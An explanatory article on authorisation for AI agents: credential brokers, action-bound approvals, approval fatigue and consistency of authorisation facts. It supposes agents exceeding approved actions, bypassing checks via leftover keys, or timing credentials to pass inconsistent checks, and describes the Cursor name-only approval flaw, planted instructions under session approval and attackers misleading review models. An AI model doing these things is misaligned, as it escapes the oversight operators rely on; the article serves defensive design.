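Under He and Yu's design, agents have no credentials that can change live systems. If an agent could log in to AWS and open the port itself, a careless or compromised one could bypass these checks, and the certificate would serve only as an audit document.

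Once a request passes, the broker obtains a short-lived credential for that operation on that firewall. AWS permissions cannot always restrict a rule to a particular port, so the call goes through the broker's proxy, which checks the port and address range against the contract before forwarding the call. If neither the platform nor the proxy could enforce one of the limits, the scope check would fail and the broker would not request a credential.

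The credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. On AWS they last 900 seconds, the shortest period allowed. An AWS credential could therefore remain usable for nearly 15 minutes after a change that took a fraction of a second. He and Yu rely on its narrow scope and the proxy to limit the damage if someone steals it.

This arrangement protects the company from its agents by concentrating power in the broker, which can take on powerful administrative roles. An attacker who took over the broker could do more than one who took over a single agent, and He and Yu assume that the broker is secure. If the broker stops working, no agent can make changes.

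### Single use and crashes

An attacker who could submit a valid certificate repeatedly could do harm by repeating a payment, although some actions, such as opening the same port, are harmless to repeat. Before requesting a credential, the broker writes the certificate's identifier and single-use number into a database that refuses duplicates. If two copies of the broker receive the same certificate at once, only one can write the entry, and the other refuses the request.

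All copies of the broker have to share this database. Otherwise they could miss repeats, as services that check transaction tokens can.

If the broker crashes after recording the number but before calling the platform, the number stays used even though the change was not made, and the agent needs a new certificate. This wastes a valid permission but cannot cause a duplicate change.

A crash during or just after the call is harder to handle because the broker doesn't know whether the change went through. The broker therefore attaches a label to the call, calculated from the identifier and single-use number. After restarting, it uses the label to query the platform about whether the change happened. Some platforms don't support this query, in which case the broker treats the certificate as used. Someone may still have to inspect the target before the agent tries again.

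He and Yu simulated 50 crashes, 25 before the call and 25 during or after it. None of the crashes before the call led to a change. For the others, the recovery software recorded every outcome correctly and made no duplicates, but these results apply only to platforms that support such labels.

### Another route to the same resource

He and Yu sketch a proof that no agent can change a live system without a valid certificate. They assume that the platform accepts changes only from the broker and from separately controlled emergency accounts that agents cannot use. If an agent can run an old deployment script that still has its own key, the agent can bypass all eight checks.

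Closing such routes mostly requires configuration. On AWS, He and Yu propose a company-wide rule that denies high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or a session it created. On Kubernetes, agents' accounts can propose changes and read data but cannot create, update or delete protected resources. A further check rejects any change without an identifier and single-use number that match the broker's records.

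A company has to do this for every system its agents can reach, and continue as engineers add accounts and tools. He and Yu acknowledge that moving an older environment to this model is complex. The *CONTINUITY* prototype's test showed that cryptography cannot compensate for a route left open.

### How much delay the checks add

He and Yu measured the broker over 5,000 trials, with one request at a time. The table gives medians.

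| | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Change made directly | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Delay added by the broker | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Part spent reading live state | 12.1 ms (42.9%) | 85.3 ms (62.3%) |
| Part spent obtaining a credential | 12.1 ms (42.9%) | 46.7 ms (34.1%) |

Verifying the signature and matching the contract took less than 0.3 ms. This excludes the time the admission service needs to evaluate a proposal and issue a certificate.

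The paper's conclusion gives a delay of 195 ms for AWS instead of 136.9 ms. The paper also gives two different times for obtaining an AWS credential, 46.7 ms and 105.2 ms, and using the larger one would explain the difference. Either delay is small for a firewall change, but it could add up for an agent that makes thousands of changes in sequence.

Capacity may be a bigger problem. The prototype handled up to 820 requests per second on Kubernetes but only 240 on AWS, because of Amazon's limits on issuing credentials.

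Dropping the live-state check would cut the broker's delay on AWS to 51.6 ms, but it was the only check that detected the missing subnet. Running independent queries at the same time, as He and Yu suggest, would be a more sensible way to save time. They also suggest reusing recent readings where policy permits, but that brings back some of the risk the check was meant to remove.

### What EBL-Core adds

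EBL-Core, published in September 2026, specifies what a system must record and check but leaves the choice of software open. It requires several things that the broker's certificate does not:

- **A structured statement of the user's intention.** The final action must stay within it, so a request to pay Alice up to 10,000 USDC cannot become a payment of 12,000.
- **Two layers of policy.** Day-to-day rules can add restrictions but cannot weaken the organisation's root policy. In the treasury example, the root policy caps transfers at 10,000 USDC and the day-to-day policy at 9,000.
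- **A status for each required piece of evidence.** Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence cannot support an "allow".
- **A derivation.** The record includes the steps from the inputs to the answer, so that another program can verify them.
- **A separation between the decision and the authority.** The signed record alone does not let anyone do anything. A separate grant does, and it can end up used, expired or revoked, but never becomes available again.

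EBL-Core is also stricter about timing. It requires the final check, the use of the grant and the action to happen as one indivisible step. The broker would not meet this requirement, because it reads the live state and then calls AWS, and the state could change in between.

EBL-Core may be too strict in requiring the context to be identical to the recorded one when someone uses the grant. The context in the treasury example includes the account's balance and a version number for the ledger. If a customer deposited one dollar after the decision, the context would change and the transfer would need a new decision, even though the extra money could only help. He and Yu's tolerance avoids this, but it requires someone to decide which differences are acceptable.

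Wu and colleagues at a security company in Chengdu tested a small version of their design on simulated transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one transfer went through. In another 100 trials, they sent one request to use a grant and another to revoke it at the same time, and no transfer happened after a revocation.

These results are encouraging but come from an easy setting. One program held the grants in memory, where a lock let only one request proceed at a time, and the transfer was a test effect under the same lock. A real payment happens in a bank's system, which the program cannot lock. Wu and colleagues describe the software as an executable specification, not something for production use.

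### Deriving authority from the record

A company could keep excellent records of its decisions while its agents still use broad credentials. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes deriving the credential from the approved record instead. The agent's identity still informs the decision, but it no longer gives the agent power to make the change.

Suppose an agent proposes to shut down a server that looks unused. The system records the proposed action, the server's traffic and dependencies, the relevant policies, an assessment of the risk, and the maximum authority an approval could grant. Seven evaluators of five kinds, including policy checkers, a simulator and a link to a human reviewer, examine the same record. At least four evaluators, representing at least three kinds, must approve a high-risk change.

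If they approve, the broker creates a credential that obeys this rule:

scope of credential ≤ limits in the record

Here, the credential allows one action on one server for five minutes, and only if the server is receiving no traffic. The broker checks the traffic again just before the shutdown. It can narrow the credential further but cannot widen it.

He and Yu tested this on 10,000 artificial requests in a simulated cloud. A conventional role allowed changes to 450 resources on average, while each derived credential allowed changes to only one. When they kept the records but went back to broad credentials, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approved action became possible. This follows directly from the design, but it shows that even a complete record cannot restrain an agent whose credential is not limited to what the record approves.

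### Replaying a decision for audit

An ordinary log can show that an agent shut down a server, but often not why the system allowed it. In the same test, auditors could reconstruct the whole path from proposal to outcome for 9,991 of the 10,000 requests. They could do this for only 2,300 requests with standard logs, and for 5,870 with logs from a system that checked policy first but still used broad credentials. The nine failures occurred because He and Yu had deliberately removed receipts.

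The comparison somewhat favours the new system because He and Yu designed its records to contain exactly what the auditors would look for. Still, it illustrates how much an investigator loses when the policy version, the evidence and the approvals are in separate logs or are not logged at all.

Testing whether the decision was right under the rules, rather than just reconstructing what happened, requires a second program to run the recorded inputs through the recorded policy version and compare the answers. Wu and colleagues' verification program did this and gave the expected result in all 34 of their test cases. But it shares code with the decision program for putting records into standard form and calculating digests, so a fault in that code could cause errors in both.

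Replay also requires keeping the inputs, not just their digests. The median record in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* was 11.2 kilobytes. That is little for occasional server shutdowns, but it would add up for an agent that reads thousands of files a day. The paper proposes reserving the full procedure for high-stakes changes.

### What a valid record cannot show

A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the evidence in the record may still be false. He and Yu acknowledge that the admission service remains at risk from false evidence signed by a compromised but authorised source. For example, a faulty monitor might report that the subnet is in service after it has gone, and the admission service would issue a valid certificate based on that report.

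The broker's live-state check helps only if its information comes from a different source than the admission service's. In He and Yu's design, the same monitors may supply both, so one false report could pass both checks. Even if every report is accurate, the reports may describe different moments, and the facts in them may never have all been true at the same time.

EBL-Core's "valid" status has the same limit. It means a piece of evidence met the stated requirements, such as coming from an approved source and not having expired. A manager's approval can meet these requirements even if the manager did not understand the request.

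The record also cannot show that the agent understood the user. EBL-Core starts with a structured statement of the user's intention and does not cover how that statement is produced. If a model misreads a message and enters Bob as the recipient instead of Alice, EBL-Core would detect a later substitution but not the original mistake, so it would make sure that the money goes to Bob.

The same could happen with the firewall. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to open a service to the Berlin office, and the agent looks up Madrid's address range instead. The subnet is in service, the policy allows the change and the request matches the certificate, so all eight checks pass. The mistake would probably be caught only if someone who knew Berlin's addresses saw the exact range before the port opened.

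## Tying a person's approval to one exact action

Someone who knows Berlin's addresses can catch the wrong range only if the approval request displays it. The system must then ensure that the agent opens the port only to the range this person approved. An "Approve" button alone does not ensure this, because the stored values the software uses can differ from what the person saw on the screen.

### What an approval has to identify

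Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills wants to send $4,800 to a supplier called Northgate. Company policy requires a manager's approval for any payment above $1,000. A sound approval record would contain:

- **Approver and authority:** the finance manager, who may approve payments of up to $10,000
- **Action and arguments:** pay $4,800 for invoice 881 to Northgate's account, with the full account number
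- **Policy version:** version 6 of the payment rules
- **State shown to the approver:** the invoice, the amount owed and a note that the account matches the one on file
- **Expiry:** 15:00 today
- **Number of uses:** one

The manager's authority matters because a junior colleague could click the same button. The state shown to the manager helps an investigator tell whether the manager was careless or relied on a screen that displayed incorrect information.

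In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft that tests one coding agent, Wang (2026) proposes a token covering seven fields: the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. A separate program issues the token using a key it never passes to the agent. The fields don't include the policy version or what the approver saw, although Wang discusses descriptions that misrepresent an action. To avoid misleading the approver, the system should build the approval screen from the values it will execute, not from the agent's summary.

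In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a reviewer approves one call by issuing a permit that lists the operation and each argument's role, type and exact value. The call must match an unused permit and also pass the ordinary policy. If the policy allows one email per task, a second permit does not allow a second email.

### When the payment changes after approval

A system could record the manager's decision as approval of the tool "make_payment", or it could store a digest of the whole payment with an expiry time and number of uses. The table compares what each approval allows the agent to do next.

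| Agent's request | Approval of the tool's name | Approval of the digest, for one use before 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to Northgate's account | Allows | Allows |
| $5,800 to the same account | Allows | Refuses |
| $4,800 to a different account | Allows | Refuses |
| The approved payment a second time | Allows | Refuses |
| The approved payment, first attempted at 15:30 | Allows | Refuses |

The digest catches the changed amount and the changed payee. A repeated or late payment still has the right digest, so the system needs the use count and expiry time to refuse it. Other rules, such as a spending cap, might stop some of the payments in the middle column, but the approval itself would not.

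*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a design decision, accepted in September 2026, for Microsoft's agent governance toolkit to use approvals that are bound to an action and fail closed.

An action can have effects that the person did not approve, even when its digest matches. Wang gives the example of a developer who approves a command to save some changes to a project's history. The project's own automation adds another edited file before saving. The agent runs exactly the approved command, so every recorded field matches, but it also saves a file the developer did not mean to include. If a command starts a script, the approval should therefore cover the script's contents as well as the command.

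### Cursor's approval by name

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can start outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. To do so, it uses a configuration that contains a name, a command and the command's arguments. A released version of Cursor asked the user to approve each configuration once and tied that approval only to the name.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the user's approval to the configuration's name. If the command or arguments changed later, the old approval still applied and the user received no new request.

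Charikov and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to a configuration, even an added space, now requires a new approval. MITRE's vulnerability record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), also lists version 1.3 as the fix and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

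The fix prompts for approval again even after a change as small as an extra space, which usually makes no difference to a command. This is sensible for configurations, which people seldom change, but it would be much more annoying with an agent that writes a slightly different command every few seconds.

### Changes that need no new approval

Changes that affect only how software writes an action down are the easiest to excuse. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that puts each action into a standard form before calculating its digest. In one example, an agent writes the same email request in three ways. The second version reorders the fields, and the third adds a space at the end of the message and an extra empty field. All three produce the same digest, so they count as one action.

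A space rarely matters at the end of an email but might in a password or file name, so ignoring one requires a judgement about meaning. Faramesh also treats some words as synonyms, such as "prod" and "production". If an engineer wrongly lists two different systems as synonyms, approval to change one will also cover the other.

An approval can also let the action change within limits that the approver saw. If the manager approves "up to $4,800 for invoice 881, to this account", and the agent finds a 2% discount for early payment, it can pay $4,704 without asking again. Wu and colleagues similarly allow fees up to a fixed limit in a treasury transfer.

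A smaller payment isn't always safer, however. Under the same approval, the agent could pay $100 and leave the company with a late fee. "The full amount owed, up to $4,800" would be a better limit, although the system would then have to check the amount owed against a source other than the agent. A new payee should always need a new approval, because permission to pay one account doesn't imply permission to pay another.

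Retrying with the same permit after an error could pay Northgate twice. *Agenra* prevents this by treating a permit as used even if the tool fails. Similarly, He and Yu's broker treats a certificate as used when it cannot determine whether a change went through.

### One call, a class, a plan or a session

Approving each call separately gives the approver the most detail but also the most work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval in 15 systems and reports that released products most commonly request approval for a single command or call. Some products request approval for each literal command, while others identify only the tool, which brings back the problem of name-only approval.

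A class approval covers multiple calls that fit a description. The manager might let the agent pay up to $200 at a time to ten listed suppliers until Friday. The approval also needs a cap on total spending, or the agent could make a hundred such payments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a simpler version. Its users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

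Under plan approval, a person approves a series of steps in one decision. This helps when the order or purpose of the steps matters, but a plan such as "pay this week's invoices" doesn't specify the payees or amounts. Devin, a coding agent, therefore has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code change. A payment agent could get approval for its plan, look up the invoices, and then present a list of twelve exact payments and their total. One digest could cover the whole list, so the manager could approve all twelve payments in one decision.

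Session approval is the loosest of these if it covers everything the agent can do until the user closes the program. If an outsider plants an instruction in a document in the third hour, the agent can follow it under the approval the user gave in the first minute. Session approval is reasonable when other limits make the session harmless, such as a test environment with no live data or outside connections.

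### What happens while an action waits

Faramesh has three possible answers to a request: permit, defer and deny. "Defer" plays the role that "escalate" played earlier, but the action can also wait for something other than a person, such as a policy update. For the Northgate payment, the process would be:

1. The system puts the payment into standard form and calculates its digest.
2. The rules find that the payment needs a manager's approval and that there is none, so the answer is "defer".
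3. The system stores the suspended payment with its digest. No money moves.
4. The manager approves, and the system adds the approval to the facts that the rules use.
5. The rules evaluate the same payment again. The answer may now be "permit", but it could be "deny" if the company has blocked Northgate in the meantime.
6. The program that makes the payment accepts it only with a signed permit for the same digest.

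The best feature of this process is that the manager's approval is only one input to the policy check and does not release the payment directly. A payment that the policy forbids altogether stays blocked even if a manager approves it.

A request for approval also needs a time limit. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, an uncertain call enters a queue and the agent pauses. If the user refuses or the time limit passes, the system blocks the call and logs it. Treating silence as consent would be dangerous, because an agent could get a call approved by asking while its user was asleep.

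*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name, its parameters and the risk assessment as a snapshot, so the agent can do other work while it waits for approval. The agent cannot alter the parameters during the wait because the system resumes the saved call after approval. The facts around the request can still change, which is why Faramesh's second evaluation is useful.

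Fatmi, who works for the organisation that develops Faramesh, tested a prototype on a single computer. When 500 identical requests waited for one approval, all 500 received the same result. In another test, a million duplicate requests caused no double executions. This protection could block a legitimate second payment of the same amount unless the digest includes something that differs, such as the invoice number.

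The results on bypassing the system are less clear. Fatmi reports that none of the listed bypass attempts succeeded, but also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. By the paper's definition, about 7 in every 10,000 attempts therefore executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but this does not fully explain why any attempt executed without one.

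### Whether more requests give more protection

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This would be very safe if people read every request carefully. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, close to the 93% in the report that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

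Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews Codex's requests at OpenAI. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where Codex needs no approval. The reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 713 of the other 720, or about 99%, so a person who approves 97% could in principle be doing a good job.

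In a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

People may be more careful at work than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also does not explain how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous command, and testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Even so, the 13.6% figure would have to be very wrong for the protection to be good.

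Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures as it made auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the comparison.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

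Frequent approval requests also lead some people to turn them off, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Many of the rules were very broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Python can run almost any program, so this is like approving "make_payment" for any amount. A system that asks about every small step can therefore give people less control than one that asks only about important ones.

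### Asking less often and showing more

Asking people for approval less often is safe only if something else limits or checks the remaining actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled almost 93% of actions by limiting what they could affect, without relying on anyone's attention. An automatic reviewer can check many of the others, but people may never see its mistakes. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer.

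A company should therefore have a person review some actions, such as large payments and deletions of live data, regardless of the automatic reviewer's result. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People seem to engage more with some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate is not evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show whether people catch more dangerous steps when requests are rare and detailed.

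Tying approval to one exact action does not help when the approver misjudges that action. Most of Anthropic's testers misjudged the dangerous command even though they could read its text. The request must also help the person understand what will happen.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases where each step looks acceptable but together they do something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user tells an agent never to send customer data outside the company. The agent exports a customer list, turns it into a spreadsheet and then asks to email "report.xlsx" to a contractor. The paper's Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks where data came from and organises the approval request around the consequence of the pending action. In this example, the request could show the user's original instruction and state that the attachment contains the customer list and that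 the contractor is outside the company.

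## Whether the recorded facts were ever true at the same time

Besides a person's approval, a decision relies on other facts, which may come from a staff directory, a project database and a monitoring system. A decision point usually reads these one after another. Each fact can be correct when it is read, but the finished record may still combine facts that were never all true at the same time.

Suppose a company lets an agent release new code for a project only if the engineer it works for is a release manager and also belongs to the project. One morning the engineer changes jobs:

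| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The agent asks to release the code |
| 10:00 | The decision point reads the staff directory, which lists the engineer as a release manager |
| 10:01 | The engineer's department removes the role |
| 10:02 | The project's leader adds the engineer to the project |
| 10:03 | The decision point reads the project database, which lists the engineer as a member, and makes its decision |

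The record now lists the engineer as both a release manager and a project member, so the policy allows the release, but the engineer was never both at once. A signature on the record would not reveal the mistake, because both readings are genuine. An auditor who reran the decision from the same record would get the same wrong answer.

### Five levels of consistency

*Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)* (Lee and Winslett, 2006) studies systems that collect certified facts from many sources over time. Such a collection resembles a snapshot of the whole system, but nothing ensures that the facts were all true at the same time. The paper defines four levels of consistency that a decision point could demand. *Safety and Consistency of Subject Attributes for Attribute-Based Pre-Authorization Systems* (Shakarami and Sandhu, 2019) restates these levels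 and adds a fifth, called forward-looking consistency, which takes into account when the request arrived.

In the table, a fact's lifetime is the period between its stated start and end dates. Someone may withdraw the fact before the end date, as the department did with the engineer's role.

| Level | Requirement | Answer for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | A check before the decision found each fact valid at least once | Allow |
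| Internal | All the lifetimes overlap, and nobody withdrew any fact before all of them had started | Refuse, if the decision point knows of the removal at 10:01 |
| Restricted incremental | All the lifetimes overlap, and no fact has expired | Refuse, if the decision point knows of the removal |
| Interval | All the facts were valid together during some interval | Refuse |
| Forward-looking | All the facts were valid together at some point after the request | Refuse |

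A programmer who checks each fact once and moves on gets incremental consistency. Lee and Winslett showed that the most intuitive notion of consistency can fail to provide basic safety. In the engineer's case, this could easily happen without an attacker.

The two middle levels would catch the problem if the decision point received notice of the removal. But it last read the role at 10:00, and the role's stated end date may be months away, so the two lifetimes appear to overlap.

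Interval consistency doesn't depend on hearing about the removal, because the decision point has to establish that the facts overlapped. It can do so if:

latest start time ≤ earliest "last confirmed" time

The project membership started at 10:02, after the role. The decision point last confirmed the role at 10:00 and the membership at 10:03. It refuses the request because it has no evidence that the role still held when the membership started.

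It could read the role again at 10:04. If the department had not changed the role, this reading would establish that both facts were true from 10:02 to 10:03, and the release could go ahead. The calculation works only if each service reports when a fact began, and gives it a new start time if someone removes and later restores it. The services' clocks must also agree closely enough that an apparent overlap is real.

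Interval consistency can still rest on old evidence. Suppose the engineer had held both positions all week when the decision point confirmed them at 09:00, and the department removed the role at 09:30. When the agent makes its request at 09:59, the 09:00 readings still establish an interval in which both facts were true. Forward-looking consistency would require new readings after 09:59, which would show that the role was gone. Even this level doesn't cover changes between the decision and the agent's action.

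### Whose needs set the level

Lee and Winslett argue that the level of consistency needed for authorisation depends solely on the security needs of whoever evaluates the policy. In most other distributed computing, machines need a consistent view because they share work. If two servers record different balances for the same bank account, both may act wrongly, so both benefit from following a common procedure.

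In the engineer's case, an improper release would damage the release system, not the staff directory, so the directory's operators have little reason to freeze their records while another department's software evaluates a request. The decision point therefore has to obtain the assurance it needs without their help, for example by repeating its checks. Lee and Winslett say their algorithms do this with minimal overhead.

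This seems right about who should choose the level, though "solely" is a little strong if it suggests that nobody else is affected. A customer whose data the agent releases may care a great deal about how strict the decision point's check was. Choosing the level this way lets one company apply different levels to the same facts. Incremental consistency may be adequate for a request to read the lunch menu, but a request to delete a database should face a stricter test.

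Lee (2008), in *Towards Practical and Secure Decentralized Attribute-Based Authorization Systems*, warns that attackers can force systems to make decisions based on inconsistent states. An agent that supplies its own credentials might do this by choosing when to present them. It could present one credential just before it expires, wait until it qualifies for another, and then present that one to complete the required set.

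Establishing an overlap is harder when the decision point can't access all the evidence. A hospital's staffing service, for instance, might confirm that a doctor may treat a patient but withhold the doctor's shifts and ward. That confirmation could combine readings from different times. Lee, Minami and Winslett modified a system that hides evidence in this way so that it enforced two kinds of consistency without breaking its confidentiality rules, and reported modest overheads (*Lightweight consistency enforcement schemes for distributed proofs with hidden subtrees*, 2007). Much the same problem arises when an agent relies on another agent's "yes" without seeing the evidence behind it.

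### Asking for the new value

A decision point can recheck a fact in two ways. A revocation check shows only whether the old fact is still valid. A refresh requests the current value and shows whether the fact is unchanged, has a new value or is no longer valid. Shakarami and Sandhu identify checking freshness instead of revocation as a next step for their levels.

Suppose the department removed the engineer's role at 10:01 because it had promoted the engineer to head of releases, and the policy accepts either role. A revocation check at 10:04 would show that the old role was gone, so the decision point would refuse a request that met the policy. A refresh would return the new role, with a start time of 10:01. Both requirements have been met since 10:02, so the release can proceed.

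A refresh never blocks a request that a revocation check would have allowed, because both methods give the same answer when nothing has changed. If something has changed, the refresh avoids some wrongful refusals, and it is no less safe as long as the decision point tests the new value against the policy. For example, the decision point would still refuse if the department had moved the engineer to a trainee role.

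A refresh could be helpful for agents, whose configurations may change often. If a company replaces one approved version of an agent with another, a revocation check on the old version would stop the agent's work, but a refresh would find the new version. However, the service has to disclose the new value, which may reveal more about a person or agent than a plain "no".

Shakarami and Sandhu define their levels for the requester's attributes and leave other stale information to future work. Policies are harder to refresh than attributes. A new policy may require a fact that the decision point hasn't collected, and the policy could change again while the decision point fetches that fact. In principle this could repeat indefinitely, though few companies change their policies that quickly.

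### Servers with different policies

A recorded policy version identifies the rules that one decision point used. But an agent's task may involve several servers, and a policy update may not reach them all at once. *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) examines this problem for transactions, groups of database operations that must all succeed or all be undone.

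In one example, a sales representative called Bob reads a customer database after proving that he works in a certain region. The database gives him a credential recording that he passed the check. His company then moves him to another region and changes the policy, but the change doesn't reach the inventory database straight away. When Bob presents his credential there, the inventory database applies the old policy and lets him in, even though he no longer works in the region he proved earlier.

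Iskander and colleagues define two standards for the policy versions used in a transaction:

- **View consistency:** every server involved used the same version, so ver(Pᵢ) = ver(Pⱼ) for any two servers i and j.
- **Global consistency:** every server involved used the latest version, so ver(Pᵢ) = ver(P), where P is the newest policy.

If three servers all use version 6 after an administrator has published version 7, they meet the standard for view consistency because their versions match, but not the standard for global consistency because version 6 is out of date.

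To get the servers to use the same policy version, a coordinating program has each one evaluate its part of the transaction and report the result and its policy version. If the versions match, the transaction continues only if every result was "true". If they differ, the coordinator instructs the servers with old versions to update and evaluate again. View consistency needs at most two rounds, but global consistency could need more if the coordinator looks up the latest version in each round and administrators keep changing the policy.

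The designers also have to decide when to check. Iskander and colleagues compare four schemes:

- **Deferred:** servers check authorisation only at the end, just before the transaction becomes final.
- **Punctual:** each server checks when it handles an operation, and all of them check again at the end.
- **Incremental punctual:** each server checks as it goes, and the transaction stops if the policy versions don't match.
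- **Continuous:** each new operation triggers another check of all the earlier ones.

The table applies their worst-case formulas for view consistency to a transaction with ten operations on ten servers.

| Scheme | Messages | Authorisation checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 60 | 19 |
| Punctual | 60 | 29 |
| Incremental punctual | 40 | 10 |
| Continuous | 150 | 55 |

The incremental punctual scheme saves work by abandoning a transaction when it finds a newer policy, whereas the continuous scheme updates the other servers and carries on. Incremental punctual also doesn't repeat earlier checks, so it could miss that Bob had lost his region if his credential lapsed between two operations. The continuous scheme needs u(u + 1)/2 checks for u operations, so a transaction with 100 operations would need 5,050 checks.

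When policies seldom change, Iskander and colleagues recommend deferred checks for short transactions and punctual checks for longer ones. When policies are likely to change during a transaction, they prefer incremental punctual checks for shorter transactions and continuous checks for long ones. They base these recommendations on counts of messages and checks, not on measured delays.

Deferred checks also assume that users see no data until the transaction is final, and that a failed transaction can be undone. Agents often break both assumptions. An agent usually has to read a customer's record before it can choose its next step, and a database can't remove that record from what the model has already read. A payment or an email sent halfway through a task may be just as hard to undo. Deferred checks would therefore be a poor choice for most agents unless something held back the data and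 actions until the transaction was final.

### The new enemy problem

Google instead put the permissions for many of its services, including Drive, Calendar and YouTube, into one system, Zanzibar. It stores more than two trillion statements such as "this user may edit this document" (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). Google keeps copies of this data in more than 30 locations, and a copy can be a few seconds behind.

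Even a short delay in updating permissions can expose private material. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. If the system checks Bob's request against a copy of the permissions from before his removal, he can read text that Alice requested only because she thought he had lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

The order of two permission changes can matter too. Alice might remove Bob from a folder before Charlie moves new documents into it. The documents take their permissions from the folder, so if a server applies the move but not the earlier removal, Bob can open them.

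To avoid this, Zanzibar stores permissions in Spanner, Google's global database, which gives each change a timestamp. If one change leads to another, the earlier one always has the lower timestamp, even when the only link between them is a conversation outside the software, such as Alice's request to Charlie. Zanzibar evaluates each check using every change up to a single time T and none after it. A check that uses Charlie's move therefore also uses Bob's removal.

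This would settle the engineer's case if Zanzibar stored both the role and the project membership. A snapshot at 10:00 would contain only the role, and one at 10:03 would contain only the membership. No snapshot would contain both, so every check would deny the release, even if it used data several minutes old.

### A token for each version of the content

Reading from one snapshot doesn't stop Bob from reading Charlie's new text, since a snapshot from before Bob's removal is perfectly coherent. Zanzibar also has to know how recent the snapshot must be. It uses a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp in a form that other services can't interpret:

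1. At 10:00, Alice removes Bob from the document.
2. At 10:02, Charlie saves the confidential text. The document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit, and Zanzibar checks the latest permissions. It allows the edit and returns a zookie for 10:02.
3. The document service saves the zookie and the new text together, so that neither can exist without the other.
4. At 10:03, Bob tries to open the document. The service sends the zookie with its request, and Zanzibar must use a snapshot from 10:02 or later.

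Every snapshot that Zanzibar may use therefore includes Bob's removal:

T(check) ≥ T(content) > T(removal)

The zookie sets the earliest snapshot Zanzibar may use, so Zanzibar doesn't have to find the latest permissions. Suppose Alice had instead left Bob on the document until 10:04. At 10:05, Zanzibar could still use a snapshot from 10:03 and let him in. The harm is limited because Bob could have read the same text at 10:03. If Charlie adds anything after the removal, the new version gets a new zookie, and Bob can't read it.

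Services that use Zanzibar write configurations containing rules, such as that anyone who may edit a document may also view it. For each request, all the servers in a cluster also use these configurations as they stood at one time, so a single check can't mix two versions of the rules.

### Facts about an agent that Zanzibar doesn't hold

These guarantees cover permissions stored in Zanzibar and content that carries a zookie. Many of the facts on which an agent's authorisation depends fall outside both categories, such as whether a subnet is in service, how volatile a market is, which model the agent runs and what it has already read. Zanzibar checks whether a user has a certain relation to an object, so it can establish that an agent may edit a firewall, but not that opening port 443 is sensible at a given moment.

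A company could copy some of these facts into Zanzibar. Zanzibar's timestamp would then record when the copy arrived, which may be well after the fact changed. If the staff directory removes the engineer's role at 10:01 and a program copies the change at 10:06, a check at 10:03 will use a coherent snapshot that still shows the engineer in that role.

Each outside service would need to issue something like a zookie, and there would have to be a way to compare tokens from different services. Wu and colleagues' record for a treasury transfer includes a version number for the ledger, which ties the decision to one state of the account. But we can't tell whether ledger version 812 came before or after version 95 of a staff directory unless the two systems share a clock or some other ordering. Without a shared ordering, the decision point has to collect start and confirmation times instead, as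 interval consistency requires.

### What fresher data costs

Pang and colleagues decided against having Zanzibar check the latest data every time, although this would avoid outdated permissions altogether. Each check would require synchronising data around the world, which would be slow and make the system less available. Services that get no answer from Zanzibar have to deny their users access.

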